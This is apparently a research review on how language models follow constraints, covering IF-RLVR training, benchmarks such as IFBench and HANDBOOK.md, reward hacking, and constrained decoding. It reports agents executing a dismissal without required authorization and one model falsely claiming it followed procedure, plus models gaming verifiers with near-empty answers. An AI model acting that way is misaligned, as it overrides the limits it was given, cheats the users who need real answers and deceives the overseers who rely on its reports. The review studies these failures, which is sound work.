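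Pyatkin and colleagues found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt produced better scores than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on a wider variety of constraints also helped. When they added more of IFEval's own templates to a training set containing all 29 IFTrain templates, IFEval scores rose steadily, while IFBench scores depended much less on the number added.

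How a user presents a constraint can matter as much as the training. After IF-RLVR training on single prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 when the request and the constraint arrived together, and 71.7 when it had to rewrite an existing answer to meet the constraint. Adding such rewriting tasks to the training raised the first score to 54.8.

### GRPO and DPO on the same data

The programs that supply a reward can also sort responses into good and bad examples for DPO. To compare DPO with GRPO, Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five other models and paired a response that met every constraint with one that broke at least one. They then trained with DPO on about 32,000 pairs and with GRPO on the same prompts.

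| Benchmark and starting model | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, from supervised model | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| IFEval, from DPO model | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| IFBench, from supervised model | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| IFBench, from DPO model | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO clearly outperformed DPO on IFEval, where a second round of DPO slightly lowered the score. On IFBench, GRPO's advantage shrank to 3.4 points from one starting model and 1.3 points, or four prompts, from the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GRPO is better at teaching the constraints practiced in training, but weak evidence that it generalizes better.

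GRPO may do better than DPO partly because DPO needs a fully compliant response before training starts. The five models met every constraint on only 6% to 26% of the prompts, and they mostly succeeded on the same easy ones. Of all their fully correct cases, 54% had one constraint and only 2% had five. GRPO learns from the policy's own attempts and can reward partial progress on difficult prompts.

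### Why rates per constraint flatter a model

Like coverage on CommonGen, the share of individual constraints that a model follows is usually higher than the share of prompts on which it follows all of them, and the gap tends to grow with the number of constraints. If a model satisfies each of n constraints with probability p and the failures are independent, it satisfies all of them with probability pⁿ. At 98% per constraint, it satisfies all ten in only 82% of responses:

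0.98¹⁰ = 0.817

| Rate per constraint | 2 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 96% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

To satisfy ten constraints together 99% of the time, a model has to satisfy each one about 99.9% of the time.

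Constraint failures are rarely independent. A response that ignores one formatting rule may well ignore another, so more responses comply fully than if failures were independent. If a model violates each of ten constraints in 2% of its responses, the share that comply fully is 82% when failures are independent, 98% when they always occur together, and 80% when no two occur in the same response.

Models follow individual instructions more often than they follow every instruction in a prompt, even in IFEval, where each prompt has only one to three. In Zhou and colleagues' original tests, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts. For PaLM 2 S, a weaker Google model, the figures were 55.8% and 43.1%.

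When a hard constraint consists of several rules, the relevant measure is the share of responses that follow all of them, because a form with nine correct fields and one invalid field is still invalid.

### Current models on IFBench

Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent leaderboard, puts xAI's Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. Leading models scored below 50% in early 2025. Grok 4.3 still fails about one prompt in six.

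No model from the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 families is in the leaderboard's top three. These models may have scored lower, or Artificial Analysis may not have tested them. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* covers many evaluations but gives no IFBench score. IFBench was once part of the organization's main index of model ability, but its *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists IFBench as an evaluation outside the index, so Artificial Analysis may test new models on it late or not at all.

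The most recent scores for the preceding generation come from Ai2 (2026), the research institute behind IFBench, which published them in May.

| Model | IFBench |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

These scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because each one reflects a whole pipeline, including the pretraining data, the supervised examples, several kinds of reward training and the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Pyatkin and colleagues' before-and-after comparisons do isolate it, at least for small models, because the starting model stays the same.

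General ability evidently does not guarantee that a model follows constraints well. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 57 on Artificial Analysis' overall index, but Claude scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers concentrate their training on coding and tool use, and that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product. This would explain why the scores cluster by developer.

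The result for Qwen2.5-7B supports the same explanation. After IF-RLVR, this small model from 2024 scored 53.7, close to the scores of the three far more capable Claude models. The comparison is rough because different groups ran the tests, but it suggests that targeted training on this kind of constraint can make up for a large difference in general ability. A high IFBench score may therefore partly reflect a developer's decision to train for such constraints, and may be a weaker guide to how well a model follows other kinds of rules.

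### Constraints on a section and on a whole document

LIFT-Bench, a benchmark by Goldstein and colleagues (October 2026), tests models on writing documents under constraints that cover different amounts of the text. In a structured task, the model receives an outline, and each constraint applies to one part of it; for example, the history section might have to be in German. In a flat task, there is no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document. Programs check constraints on language, letter case, emoji and word counts, while a language model judges whether the text includes the required content.

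The score is essentially the average share of constraints that a model satisfies. The table gives the averages for eight of the 17 models tested.

| Model | Structured tasks | Flat tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
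| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

No model scored above 0.85 on either set of flat tasks, even though flat tasks contain far fewer constraints than structured ones. When Goldstein and colleagues looked only at tasks with ten constraints or fewer, all but one of the models they compared still did significantly worse on the flat tasks than on the structured ones.

One plausible reason is that a rule covering a whole document, such as writing in capitals, can be broken in more places than the same rule applied to one section. Another possible reason is that some flat tasks combine constraints that are hard to satisfy together. The program that generates the tasks avoids conflicts among constraints of the same type, but it never checks a task's constraints as a whole. Some scores below 1.0 may therefore reflect constraints that no writer could meet together.

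Models also follow constraints less reliably when there are more of them, though the effect is much smaller for strong models. Goldstein and colleagues kept the number of constraints on a section fixed and added constraints elsewhere in the document. Each step up in the total lowered GPT-5.5's score on that section by about 1.5% and GPT-5 nano's by 5.5%. The rate measured for a constraint on its own can therefore overstate how often a model will follow it in a long list.

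Even GPT-5.5, with an average of 0.96, would satisfy all the constraints in a 20-constraint task only 44% of the time if its failures were independent.

The scores for judged constraints are probably too high. In a sample of 305 responses labeled by people, the judge accepted 45 of the 78 that people had rejected and rejected only 6 of the 227 that people had accepted. This leniency is unlikely to explain the drop on flat tasks, because judges in the same study were more lenient when they read a whole document.

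### When every rule must hold

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, July 2026) uses the stricter standard. It contains 65 simulated office tasks, each governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The model works as an agent with access to files, email, chat and other software. A typical task is to handle the day's unread emails according to the handbook. Each task uses its own version of a handbook, with different approval limits or responsible managers, so the model cannot rely on a version it has seen before.

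Programs then check the files and messages that the agent leaves behind. The benchmark has 824 criteria, an average of 12.7 per task. About 72% test whether the agent did what the handbook requires, and the rest test whether it avoided what the handbook forbids. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Each model tried each task four times.

| Model and setting | Attempts that met every criterion |
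|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, maximum reasoning | 36.2% |
| Claude Fable 5, default | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum reasoning | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5% |
| Grok 4.5, high reasoning | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% |

Much of the difficulty comes from having to meet every criterion at once. If every task had the average number of criteria and failures were independent, a pass rate of 36.2% would correspond to a success rate of about 92% on each criterion.

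Panavas and colleagues also report how often the models missed at most one criterion. Allowing one miss raises the pass rate from 21.9% to about 46% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.5% to about 32% for GPT-5.5. If misses on different criteria were independent, both would have reached about 57%. The misses therefore seem to cluster, especially for GPT-5.5, which more often missed several criteria in the same attempt. When a model missed only one criterion, it was often an important one, such as a required approval.

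HANDBOOK.md tests constraint following together with other skills. The agent also has to find the right rule in a long document, remember it over about 30 tool calls and work out how it applies. A model that obeyed every rule it found could still fail by overlooking one.

Some of the failures, however, occurred after the model had found the rule. One handbook allowed only two named employees to authorize a dismissal. A vice president who was not one of them emailed the agent to order an immediate dismissal, and GPT-5.5 carried it out in every attempt that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one, it searched for the required authorization, noted that there was none and went ahead anyway.

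In another task, a junior analyst had approved their own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up who had posted the approval, but mistook the analyst for the company's financial controller and cleared the expense, even though the run used the maximum reasoning setting. Across the benchmark, more reasoning raised the scores of Claude models by two or three points, made no difference to GPT-5.5 and lowered the score of GLM 5.2.

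The models' own reports were also unreliable. A third task barred models from submitting an insurance request if the patient's laboratory results were more than six months old. The results were one day too old, and the date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the file and then reported that it had strictly followed the procedure. A developer who relies on such reports instead of an external check would count many violations as successes.

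The scores are improving quickly. No model exceeded 25% when Surge AI released its benchmark in June 2026, and the July results predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For the near term, Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing hard controls outside the model, with fixed programs that block forbidden actions before the agent carries them out.

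## What do models give up when only the constraint is rewarded?

A model can satisfy a constraint by giving up most of the answer. Yoon and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open model, a question from IFBench without its constraint, and the model wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When they added the requirement that the response contain exactly five numbers, the model wrote only "No." followed by the digits 0 to 4. That response earns full credit on IFBench, but it scored 2.00 for quality.

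IFBench's verifiers check only the constraint, so they cannot distinguish this answer from a good one that also contains five numbers. To measure what the verifiers miss, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well leading models answered the underlying requests. Every model they compared did well on the requests alone and worse when the prompt included a constraint. The models that satisfied the most constraints tended to lose the most quality, so a high IFBench score may partly reflect answers with little content.

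### Why the reward favors empty answers

Bayes' rule shows what the verifier leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

P(y | x, c) ∝ P(c | y, x) × P(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that the response meets the constraint, which a verifier can check. The second is the probability of the response given the request alone, which is tiny for a string of digits when the request is for an explanation. A reward based only on the verifier omits the second factor, so it gives the digits the same score as a good answer if both meet the constraint.

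Many constraints are also easier to satisfy in a short text. If each word has a 1% chance of breaking a ban, a 114-word answer passes 32% of the time and an 18-word answer passes 83% of the time. Short answers therefore get positive advantages more often in GRPO, and the updates make them more common. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

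A minimum length encourages padding. Pyatkin and colleagues describe a model trained on constraint checks that was given a math problem about the price of flowers and told to write at least 972 words, with several keywords and six highlighted sections. The model kept repeating five highlighted keywords and did not mention flowers.

### How much quality the training costs

Yoon and colleagues measured how IF-RLVR, a training recipe that rewards a model for the checks it passes, affects quality in five settings: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without written reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. After training, the models satisfied the constraints on an average of 44.93% of IFBench prompts, up from 26.98%. Quality fell in all five settings, and the average score dropped from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

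Some of this loss could be unavoidable when a constraint is difficult to obey. But quality also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where the model complied both before and after training. In one of these, the user asked what a Python function does and allowed no word to appear more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, stayed within the limit and scored 7. After training, its entire answer was "config", which also stayed within the limit but scored 1. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by an average of 2.05 points.

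Responses also got shorter. Qwen3-1.7B's average response fell from 485 tokens to 152. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain, a set of constraints that code can check, and tracked the length of its answers during training. The median fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. By then, 38% of all answers had fewer than 30 words and still earned a reward of at least 0.8 out of 1. When one prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911–1912 revolution with no word used more than four times, the model wrote "China" and received the full reward.

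Rewarding only the constraint can also worsen a model's answers to requests without such constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues found that IF-RLVR lowered Tülu 3 8B's score from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares answers to general requests. The same training lowered its scores by only 1.1 points on GSM8K's mathematics problems and 2.3 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The model apparently kept most of its knowledge but used less of it in its answers.

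A similar pattern appears in OLMo 3, a family of open models from Ai2. Ai2 released three pairs of checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and in each pair the later checkpoint satisfied more constraints but wrote worse answers. This is weaker evidence about the cause, because OLMo 3's RLVR stage also included other tasks.

The harm varies across settings. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark whose expert-written criteria can cover tone and style as well as format and length. Yoon and colleagues used its single-turn prompts, which have about seven criteria each. In three of the five settings, IF-RLVR lowered the share of responses that met every criterion. The largest drop was for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, from 18.1% to 12.4%. But for Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the share rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. More capable models may need the shortcut less often, although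 DeepSeek V4 Pro's five digits show that a large model can still take it.

### How reliable are the quality scores?

Language models produced all of these quality scores. In the training experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol judged how well each response answered the request with the constraint removed, so it may have marked down awkward wording that the constraint made necessary. Its instructions also told it to consider depth, which may favor longer answers. These biases could explain some of the decline, but they are unlikely to explain a score of 1 for "config". Word counts also fell, and they do not depend on a judge.

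Judges can also miss real losses when they score answers separately. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, gave seven older chat models ordinary questions with trivial bans, such as no commas or no "the". Judges that saw constrained and unconstrained answers side by side rated the constrained ones 14% to 48% less comprehensive, depending on the model. When one judge scored one model's answers separately, it found an average quality drop of 3.5%, compared with 23% when it saw them side by side. Ten human raters, who did not know which answers were constrained, confirmed that content was missing.

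Yoon and colleagues' main scores also rate each answer on its own, so they may understate subtle losses. In the experiment with trivial bans, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did no training of their own, yet adding a constraint to the prompt shortened the answers. Part of the difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro's two answers may therefore come from something other than training on constraint checks.

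### A stronger KL penalty

The simplest remedy is to increase the penalty for moving away from the base model. Yoon and colleagues set β, the weight on this penalty, to 0.001 in their main runs, so even large changes are penalized only slightly. If the base model would give a certain one-word answer once in a million attempts, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of log 1,000,000, or about 13.8, and a penalty of only 0.014. If this shortcut raises the satisfaction rate by two percentage points, the added reward exceeds the penalty. At β = 0.05, the penalty would be 0.69.

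Raising the KL coefficient β to 0.05 protected quality. Qwen3-1.7B kept its original score of 3.98, compared with 2.16 at β = 0.001. But its satisfaction rate rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%, whereas it reached 41.44% with the weaker penalty. The KL penalty discourages useful changes along with harmful ones, and here it prevented almost all of the improvement. *IFDECORATOR* also reports frequent reward hacking despite a KL penalty.

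### A bonus from a preference model

Pyatkin and colleagues combined the verifier with a preference reward model. If a response earns a positive verifier reward V, its final reward depends on the preference score:

- Above 7, the reward is V + 1.
- At 7 or below, the reward is V − 0.5.

A response that scores 0 on the verifier receives no adjustment. With a single constraint worth 1 point, a good compliant answer receives 2, a poor compliant answer 0.5 and a noncompliant answer 0.

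With this reward, Tülu 3 8B scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2, close to the 33.5 it had before training. However, it scored only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, compared with 92.2 and 44.6 when the verifier supplied the whole reward. On IFBench, it kept less than a quarter of the improvement from training with the verifier alone. The runs also differed in batch size and other settings, so the bonus may not explain the whole gap. Supplying the scores also requires running another 8-billion-parameter model during training.

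The design works poorly when good compliant answers are rare. Suppose one response in a group is empty but compliant, and all the others fail. The empty response earns 0.5 and the others earn 0. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the empty response gets the same advantage as a good answer would in its place. The deduction matters only when the group also contains a better compliant answer.

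### An intent check

IFDecorator avoids this problem by giving empty answers no reward. A language model judges whether the response fulfills the intent of the user's instruction. The reward is 1 if the response passes this check and every constraint check, and 0 otherwise.

IFDecorator's developers measured hacking independently with trap instructions that they kept out of training. One trap asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets and shows the format with the word "title" as a placeholder. If the model returns the placeholder, the test records a hack. Other traps detect dummy lists and pointless repetition. In one run that used only scripts as the reward, the hack rate on these traps reached 65.7%. *IFDECORATOR* reports that the intent check reduced the hack rate from 14.53% to 7.60%. These rates count only the tricks the developers anticipated, so they may miss others.

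A version without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best complete version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 87.43%. Part of the difference may come from empty answers that IFEval would have accepted but that are of no use to the user. The check clearly adds computation, since the judge models ran on eight additional GPUs, as many as the developers used to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

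### Content requirements inside the reward

An intent check judges the response as a whole, whereas Goldstein and colleagues reward specific content. Their training set, LIFT-Train, contains 34,258 document-writing tasks. A task about the ice hockey world championships, for example, might require one section to explain how the tournament began and to use the word "tournament" at least three times. Most of the reward comes from content requirements, so a perfectly formatted response without the required content earns almost no reward.

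Under this reward, Qwen2.5-7B's median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words earned a high score. Longer answers are natural because the tasks ask for documents, but the answers did not shrink during training. Goldstein and colleagues then tried tasks without outlines, which are more like IFTrain's prompts, and again saw no collapse in length. The topics still differed from IFTrain's, so the comparison does not fully isolate the reward's effect.

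The table compares the two training sets after 180 steps. ComplexBench is another benchmark that judges content as well as form.

| Benchmark | Before training | IFTrain | LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved results on the benchmarks that resemble it. LIFT-Train avoided IFTrain's small losses on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, but its gains there were below one point. It also barely improved IFBench results, probably because it lacks unusual constraints like those in IFTrain and IFBench. A developer who needs a model to follow such constraints would have to add them to the training tasks. A language model also has to judge every content requirement, and the judge in this study was lenient.

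He and colleagues take a similar approach with more human input. They trained one model to write criteria for each prompt and another to check responses against them, using expert-written criteria and human judgments as examples. They also added criteria to prevent reward hacking. The full method raised Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF by 6.7 points.

### CALIF's likelihood range

CALIF, Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, needs no judge. It estimates P(y | x), the factor missing from the verifier's reward, with a frozen copy of the base model:

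1. Before training, the base model writes one response to the request with its constraint and one to the request alone.
2. The frozen copy computes the average log-probability per token of both responses, given only the request. The constrained response sets the lower limit of a range, and the unconstrained response sets the upper limit.
3. During training, the frozen copy scores each new response in the same way.
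4. A response inside the range earns its verifier reward plus a bonus of 0.1, provided it passes at least one check. A response below the range earns only the verifier reward. A response above it earns nothing.

If the lower limit happens to exceed the upper one, no response gets the bonus, and those above the upper limit still earn nothing.

The lower limit identifies responses that have little to do with the request. On IFBench, Qwen3-1.7B's average log-probability per token was −1.50 before training, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%. After IF-RLVR it fell to −5.91, or about 0.3%. The upper limit prevents repetitive text, which is very easy to predict. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded high probability, the model wrote long, repetitive answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

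| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Bonus for high probability | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

The size of the bonus hardly matters, since values from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality. GRPO's use of the standard deviation may explain this. When every response in a group passes the same checks, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation gives a tiny bonus the same effect as a large one.

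Across the five settings, CALIF averaged a satisfaction rate of 34.64% with a quality score of 4.59, slightly above the 4.51 before training. In 1,500 side-by-side comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol rated CALIF's answer better 1,065 times and IF-RLVR's better 222 times, with 213 ties. On three benchmarks with broader criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while IF-RLVR did so in 14.

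CALIF adds little compute, at most one pass through the frozen model for each response plus two reference responses that the base model writes for each prompt before training. The bigger drawback is weaker constraint satisfaction. CALIF achieved only 43% of IF-RLVR's average improvement, and the models still broke a constraint on nearly two thirds of the prompts. It also uses the base model as its standard for a good answer. The answers averaged 4.59 out of 10 for quality, so CALIF preserved mediocre answers more than it produced good ones.

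Yoon and colleagues also compared CALIF with a bonus from a 30-billion-parameter judge. For Tülu 3 8B, the judge's bonus gave higher quality (5.43 vs. 5.23) but a lower satisfaction rate (26.89% vs. 29.78%). Qwen3-4B with reasoning showed the same trade-off. The quality advantage may be partly artificial, because the judge in training and GPT-5.6 Sol in the final test used the same scoring instructions.

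### Writing first and adding the constraint later

Developers can also recover some of the lost content without changing the reward. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had three models answer freely and then rewrite their answers to obey a ban. When Llama 3.1 8B had to obey the ban from the start, its answers were 49% as long as its unconstrained ones. When it rewrote a finished answer, it kept 96% of the length. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose from 13% to 59%. The models could evidently write fuller compliant answers than they first produced. This method requires generating each answer twice, and the rewritten version can still break the constraint.

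## How do methods that enforce constraints during generation work, and what do they cost?

Constrained decoding blocks every token that would make a valid output impossible, so any completed text satisfies the rule. It requires no training and can add less than 10% to the time per token. However, it can steer the model toward valid texts that are much worse than others it could have written, and the methods that correct this need more computation.

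### Masking, step by step

Suppose an output must be a JSON object with one field, "x", whose value is a positive whole number. A program first compiles this rule into a finite automaton, which is a set of states and the tokens that lead from each state to the next. In the table, for simplicity, each symbol, digit or field name counts as one token.

| State | Example of the text so far | Allowed next tokens |
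|---|---|---|
| 0 | (nothing) | `{` leads to state 1 |
| 1 | `{` | `"x"` leads to state 2 |
| 2 | `{"x"` | `:` leads to state 3 |
| 3 | `{"x":` | 1 to 9 lead to state 4 |
| 4 | `{"x":4` | 0 to 9 stay in state 4, `}` leads to state 5 |
| 5 | `{"x":4}` | only the token that ends the text |

State 5 is the accepting state, the only one in which the text may end. The software then repeats four steps:

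1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
2. The program looks up the current state to find the tokens that can still lead to a valid output.
3. It masks all other tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one.
4. The software draws a token, and the automaton moves to the next state.

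In state 3, for example, the model might give 50% to a quotation mark, 30% to 4, 10% to 7 and 10% to "null". Only the two digits can continue a valid output, and together they have 40%. After masking, 4 has a probability of 75% and 7 has 25%. In general,

q(token | text so far) = π₀(token | text so far) / α if the token is allowed, and 0 otherwise

where α is the total probability that the base model π₀ gives to the allowed tokens, here 0.4. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call α the feasible mass.

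Tokens often contain several characters, such as a brace followed by a quotation mark, so the program has to translate the rule from characters into tokens. This can make the automaton much larger. In a test from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a grammar for database queries needed about 8,000 states for characters and 32,000 for tokens. Those automata were nondeterministic, meaning one character or token could lead to several states at once. The deterministic version needed about 57,000 states for characters, and the computer ran out of memory while building the token version.

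A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to unlimited depth. Some tools, such as XGrammar, therefore use context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. Others, such as Outlines, compile simpler patterns into automata. Commercial services, including OpenAI's Structured Outputs, also commonly use masking.

### Soundness and completeness

A checker, the program that decides which tokens to allow, can wrongly accept a partial text or wrongly reject one. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines a checker as sound if every partial text it accepts can become a valid output, and as complete if it accepts every partial text that can become one. For the rule above, a checker that accepts only the beginnings of `{"x":1}` is sound but incomplete, because it blocks `{"x":42}`. A checker that accepts everything is complete but unsound.

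The decoding procedure as a whole is also called sound if every text it returns satisfies the constraint, and complete if it returns every valid text with a probability above zero. Nagy and colleagues point out that a procedure that correctly checks the finished text before returning it is sound even if its checker for partial texts is not. An unsound checker then wastes time, because the model can reach a dead end and have to back up. An incomplete checker makes some valid outputs unreachable.

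### Which constraints can a program check on a partial text?

A checker has to account for what a text could become as well as what it already contains. In an example from *ChopChop*, the model must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and it has written "1+2" so far. The checker blocks a plus sign because that would make 2, an even number, one of the numbers in the sum. It allows another 2 because the text could still become "1+221".

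Sound and complete checkers exist for any format that a context-free grammar can describe. Banned words, required phrases and word counts are also easy to turn into automata. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) combines several such rules, for example to insert a passage of 25 to 30 words that contains two given phrases. In principle, an automaton can express any exact rule about texts of limited length, but it may be far too large to build.

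Rules about what a program means are harder to enforce during generation because, even if a computer can always check a finished program, there may be no algorithm that can always tell whether an unfinished one has a valid completion. Type safety, for example, prevents a program from combining incompatible kinds of values. The expression `1 + myString` looks like an error, but the model might continue it as `1 + myString.length`, which adds two numbers. No checker for this problem can be both sound and complete. Nagy and colleagues chose a complete one, which never blocks a valid program but may let the model continue one that has no valid completion.

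Soft constraints such as a friendly tone have no exact check even on a finished text, so no mask can guarantee them.

A sound mask can also fail if the model runs out of tokens. Ordinary masking checks only that a valid ending exists at some length, so a model can keep opening brackets or adding digits until it reaches its limit. When Dang and colleagues had a model write function calls of at most 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time. Reddy and colleagues measured rates of 90.8% to 98.0% on mathematics problems, and the failures probably had the same cause.

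Dang and colleagues fixed this by working backward from the token limit to find the states from which the text can still finish within it. If the limit in the earlier example is six tokens and the model has used five to write `{"x":42`, the mask allows only the closing brace. With this change, every function call was valid.

### How masking distorts the output

Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. If it continued freely, it would reach a valid ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The gold distribution, which keeps only the valid texts, gives A a share of

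0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.009 / 0.099 = 9.1%

Masking allows both openings because each can lead to a valid text. The model therefore still picks A 90% of the time, and masking then forces an ending to which the model assigned a very low probability.

| Opening | Base model | Masking | Gold distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 9.1% |
| B | 10% | 10% | 90.9% |

The gold distribution multiplies each token's probability by S, the probability that the base model would produce a valid text after that token. Masking in effect treats every nonzero S as 1.

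Reddy and colleagues show that masking's KL divergence from the base model is the average, over the texts it writes, of the sum of log(1/α) at every step. If the ending in the example is a single token, α is 1 at the first step, then 0.01 after A or 0.9 after B. The divergence is

0.9 × log(1/0.01) + 0.1 × log(1/0.9) = 4.16

The gold distribution's divergence from the base model is only −log 0.099, or 2.31. Masking satisfies the constraint but moves much further from the base model than necessary.

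Masking can produce nonsense in real text. When Zhang and colleagues required a sentence to end in "in the park", a masking tool produced a garbled phrase about a silhouette and something "heavily secured", followed by the required words. With a method that looked ahead, the model produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Looking ahead with Ctrl-G

That method is Ctrl-G, which Zhang and colleagues built to estimate S. A large language model can't calculate S directly, because it would have to consider every possible continuation. Ctrl-G uses a hidden Markov model, a much simpler model that moves through a fixed set of hidden states. Its next state and its next token depend only on its current state, which makes the calculation manageable:

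1. Before use, the language model writes millions of sample texts, and the hidden Markov model learns to imitate them.
2. A program turns the constraint into a deterministic automaton.
3. Starting at the last position and working backward, Ctrl-G calculates the probability of a valid ending for every combination of hidden state, automaton state and position.
4. During generation, it multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the hidden Markov model's estimate of S after that token, then rescales.

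A poor estimate makes the text less natural but not invalid, because the estimate is exactly zero when no valid ending remains. If the simpler model put the chances of a valid ending at 0.02 after A and 0.8 after B, Ctrl-G would choose A 18% of the time. This is double the gold distribution's share, but much closer to it than masking's 90%. The language model needs no further training, and the same hidden Markov model works for any new constraint that an automaton can express.

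Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G on CommonGen, with three to five concepts per sentence. They compared it with FUDGE, which trains a classifier to predict whether the constraint will hold; NeuroLogic A\*esque, which searches for promising sentences; and GeLaTo, Ctrl-G's predecessor. All four used GPT-2 large. BLEU-4 measures how closely the sentences match human-written ones.

| Method | Sentences with every concept | BLEU-4 |
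|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 47.0% | 24.6 |
| NeuroLogic A\*esque | 98.8% | 28.2 |
| GeLaTo | 100% | 34.1 |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 34.4 |

Ctrl-G also satisfied the constraint every time when the number of concepts rose to between six and nine. Lu and colleagues' combination of reward training and guided decoding had reached 96.73% on coverage, which is an easier measure, but they used a different model, so the two results are not directly comparable.

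In a second test, Ctrl-G guided TÜLU 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, as it inserted passages into stories. When the passage had to contain certain phrases and stay within a word range, TÜLU 2 with Ctrl-G met both constraints every time, while GPT-4 did so 27% of the time. Human raters, who did not know the constraints, gave TÜLU 2's passages an average of 3.59 out of 5 and GPT-4's 3.10. When the task was to continue a story instead, they rated GPT-4 higher, at 4.26 to 3.96. Current models would probably follow the instructions much more often than GPT-4 did, but a prompt alone would still not give them Ctrl-G's guarantee.

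### Sequential Monte Carlo

Another correction develops many partial texts, called particles, at the same time. This method, sequential Monte Carlo, repeats three steps:

1. Each particle gains one token, drawn from a proposal distribution such as the masked model.
2. Each particle receives a weight that corrects for the difference between the proposal and the target. With ordinary masking, the weight is α, the share of probability that the mask left in place.
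3. The program draws a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each in proportion to its weight. It can pick the same particle several times.

In the earlier example, suppose that 900 of 1,000 particles begin with A and 100 begin with B. At the next step, each A particle gets a weight of 0.01 and each B particle a weight of 0.9, for totals of 9 and 90. After the new draw, about 9% of the particles begin with A, as in the gold distribution.

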